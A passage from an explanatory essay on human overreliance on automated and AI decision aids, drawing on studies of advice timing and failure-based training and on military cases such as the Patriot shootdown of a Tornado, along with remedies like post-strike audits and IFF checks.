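The best-known test of changing when people see advice comes from *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), in which 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI. Some had to decide before they saw its advice, some saw the advice only if they asked for it, and some had to wait for it. Taken together, these designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing the advice with an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more.

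In the drone experiments, deciding before seeing the robot's judgement was not enough by itself to prevent deference. It might help more when an analyst has better evidence than a fading memory. For example, someone reviewing a building could classify it from recent images before seeing its label in the target database. The Patriot crew could not have done this, because they knew about the Tornado only through the system that had classified it.

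Showing advice only on request is poorly suited to some military tasks. An air defence system has to warn people about missiles they haven't noticed, and an analyst cannot ask for an opinion on a site they have never heard of. A designer could still show the location first and withhold the machine's classification until the user had examined the location. But this extra step would take time, and commanders hope to save time by using the software.

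Training may help if it includes the machine's failures. In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 24 people used an automated aid to diagnose faults in a simulated industrial process. Those who had experienced a few of the aid's failures in training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, though this did not eliminate over-reliance on the aid. The Tornado inquiry, by contrast, found that training had taught crews to trust the system and had not focused on false alarms.

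This kind of training may become more important as machines improve. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which people followed wrong advice more often when an aid was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator who has seen 500 correct recommendations has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians, but the comparison cannot show whether training was the reason. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations. They can learn this only if somebody tells them which recommendations were wrong.

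Lewis considers the failure to check what happened after a strike a bigger risk than whether a person or a machine makes the decision, because a military that does not assess the effects cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. Hudson objects that the Pentagon has no rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. Checks after strikes and a rule of this kind could keep a database error from causing another strike, but they would not stop an operator from deferring to a wrong recommendation the first time.

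Some of the most useful remedies do not involve the operator's trust. After reviewing the Tornado inquiry, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a controller after take-off and that the cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure. Either change could have alerted the Tornado's crew that their IFF was not working, allowing them to follow the procedures for returning without it.
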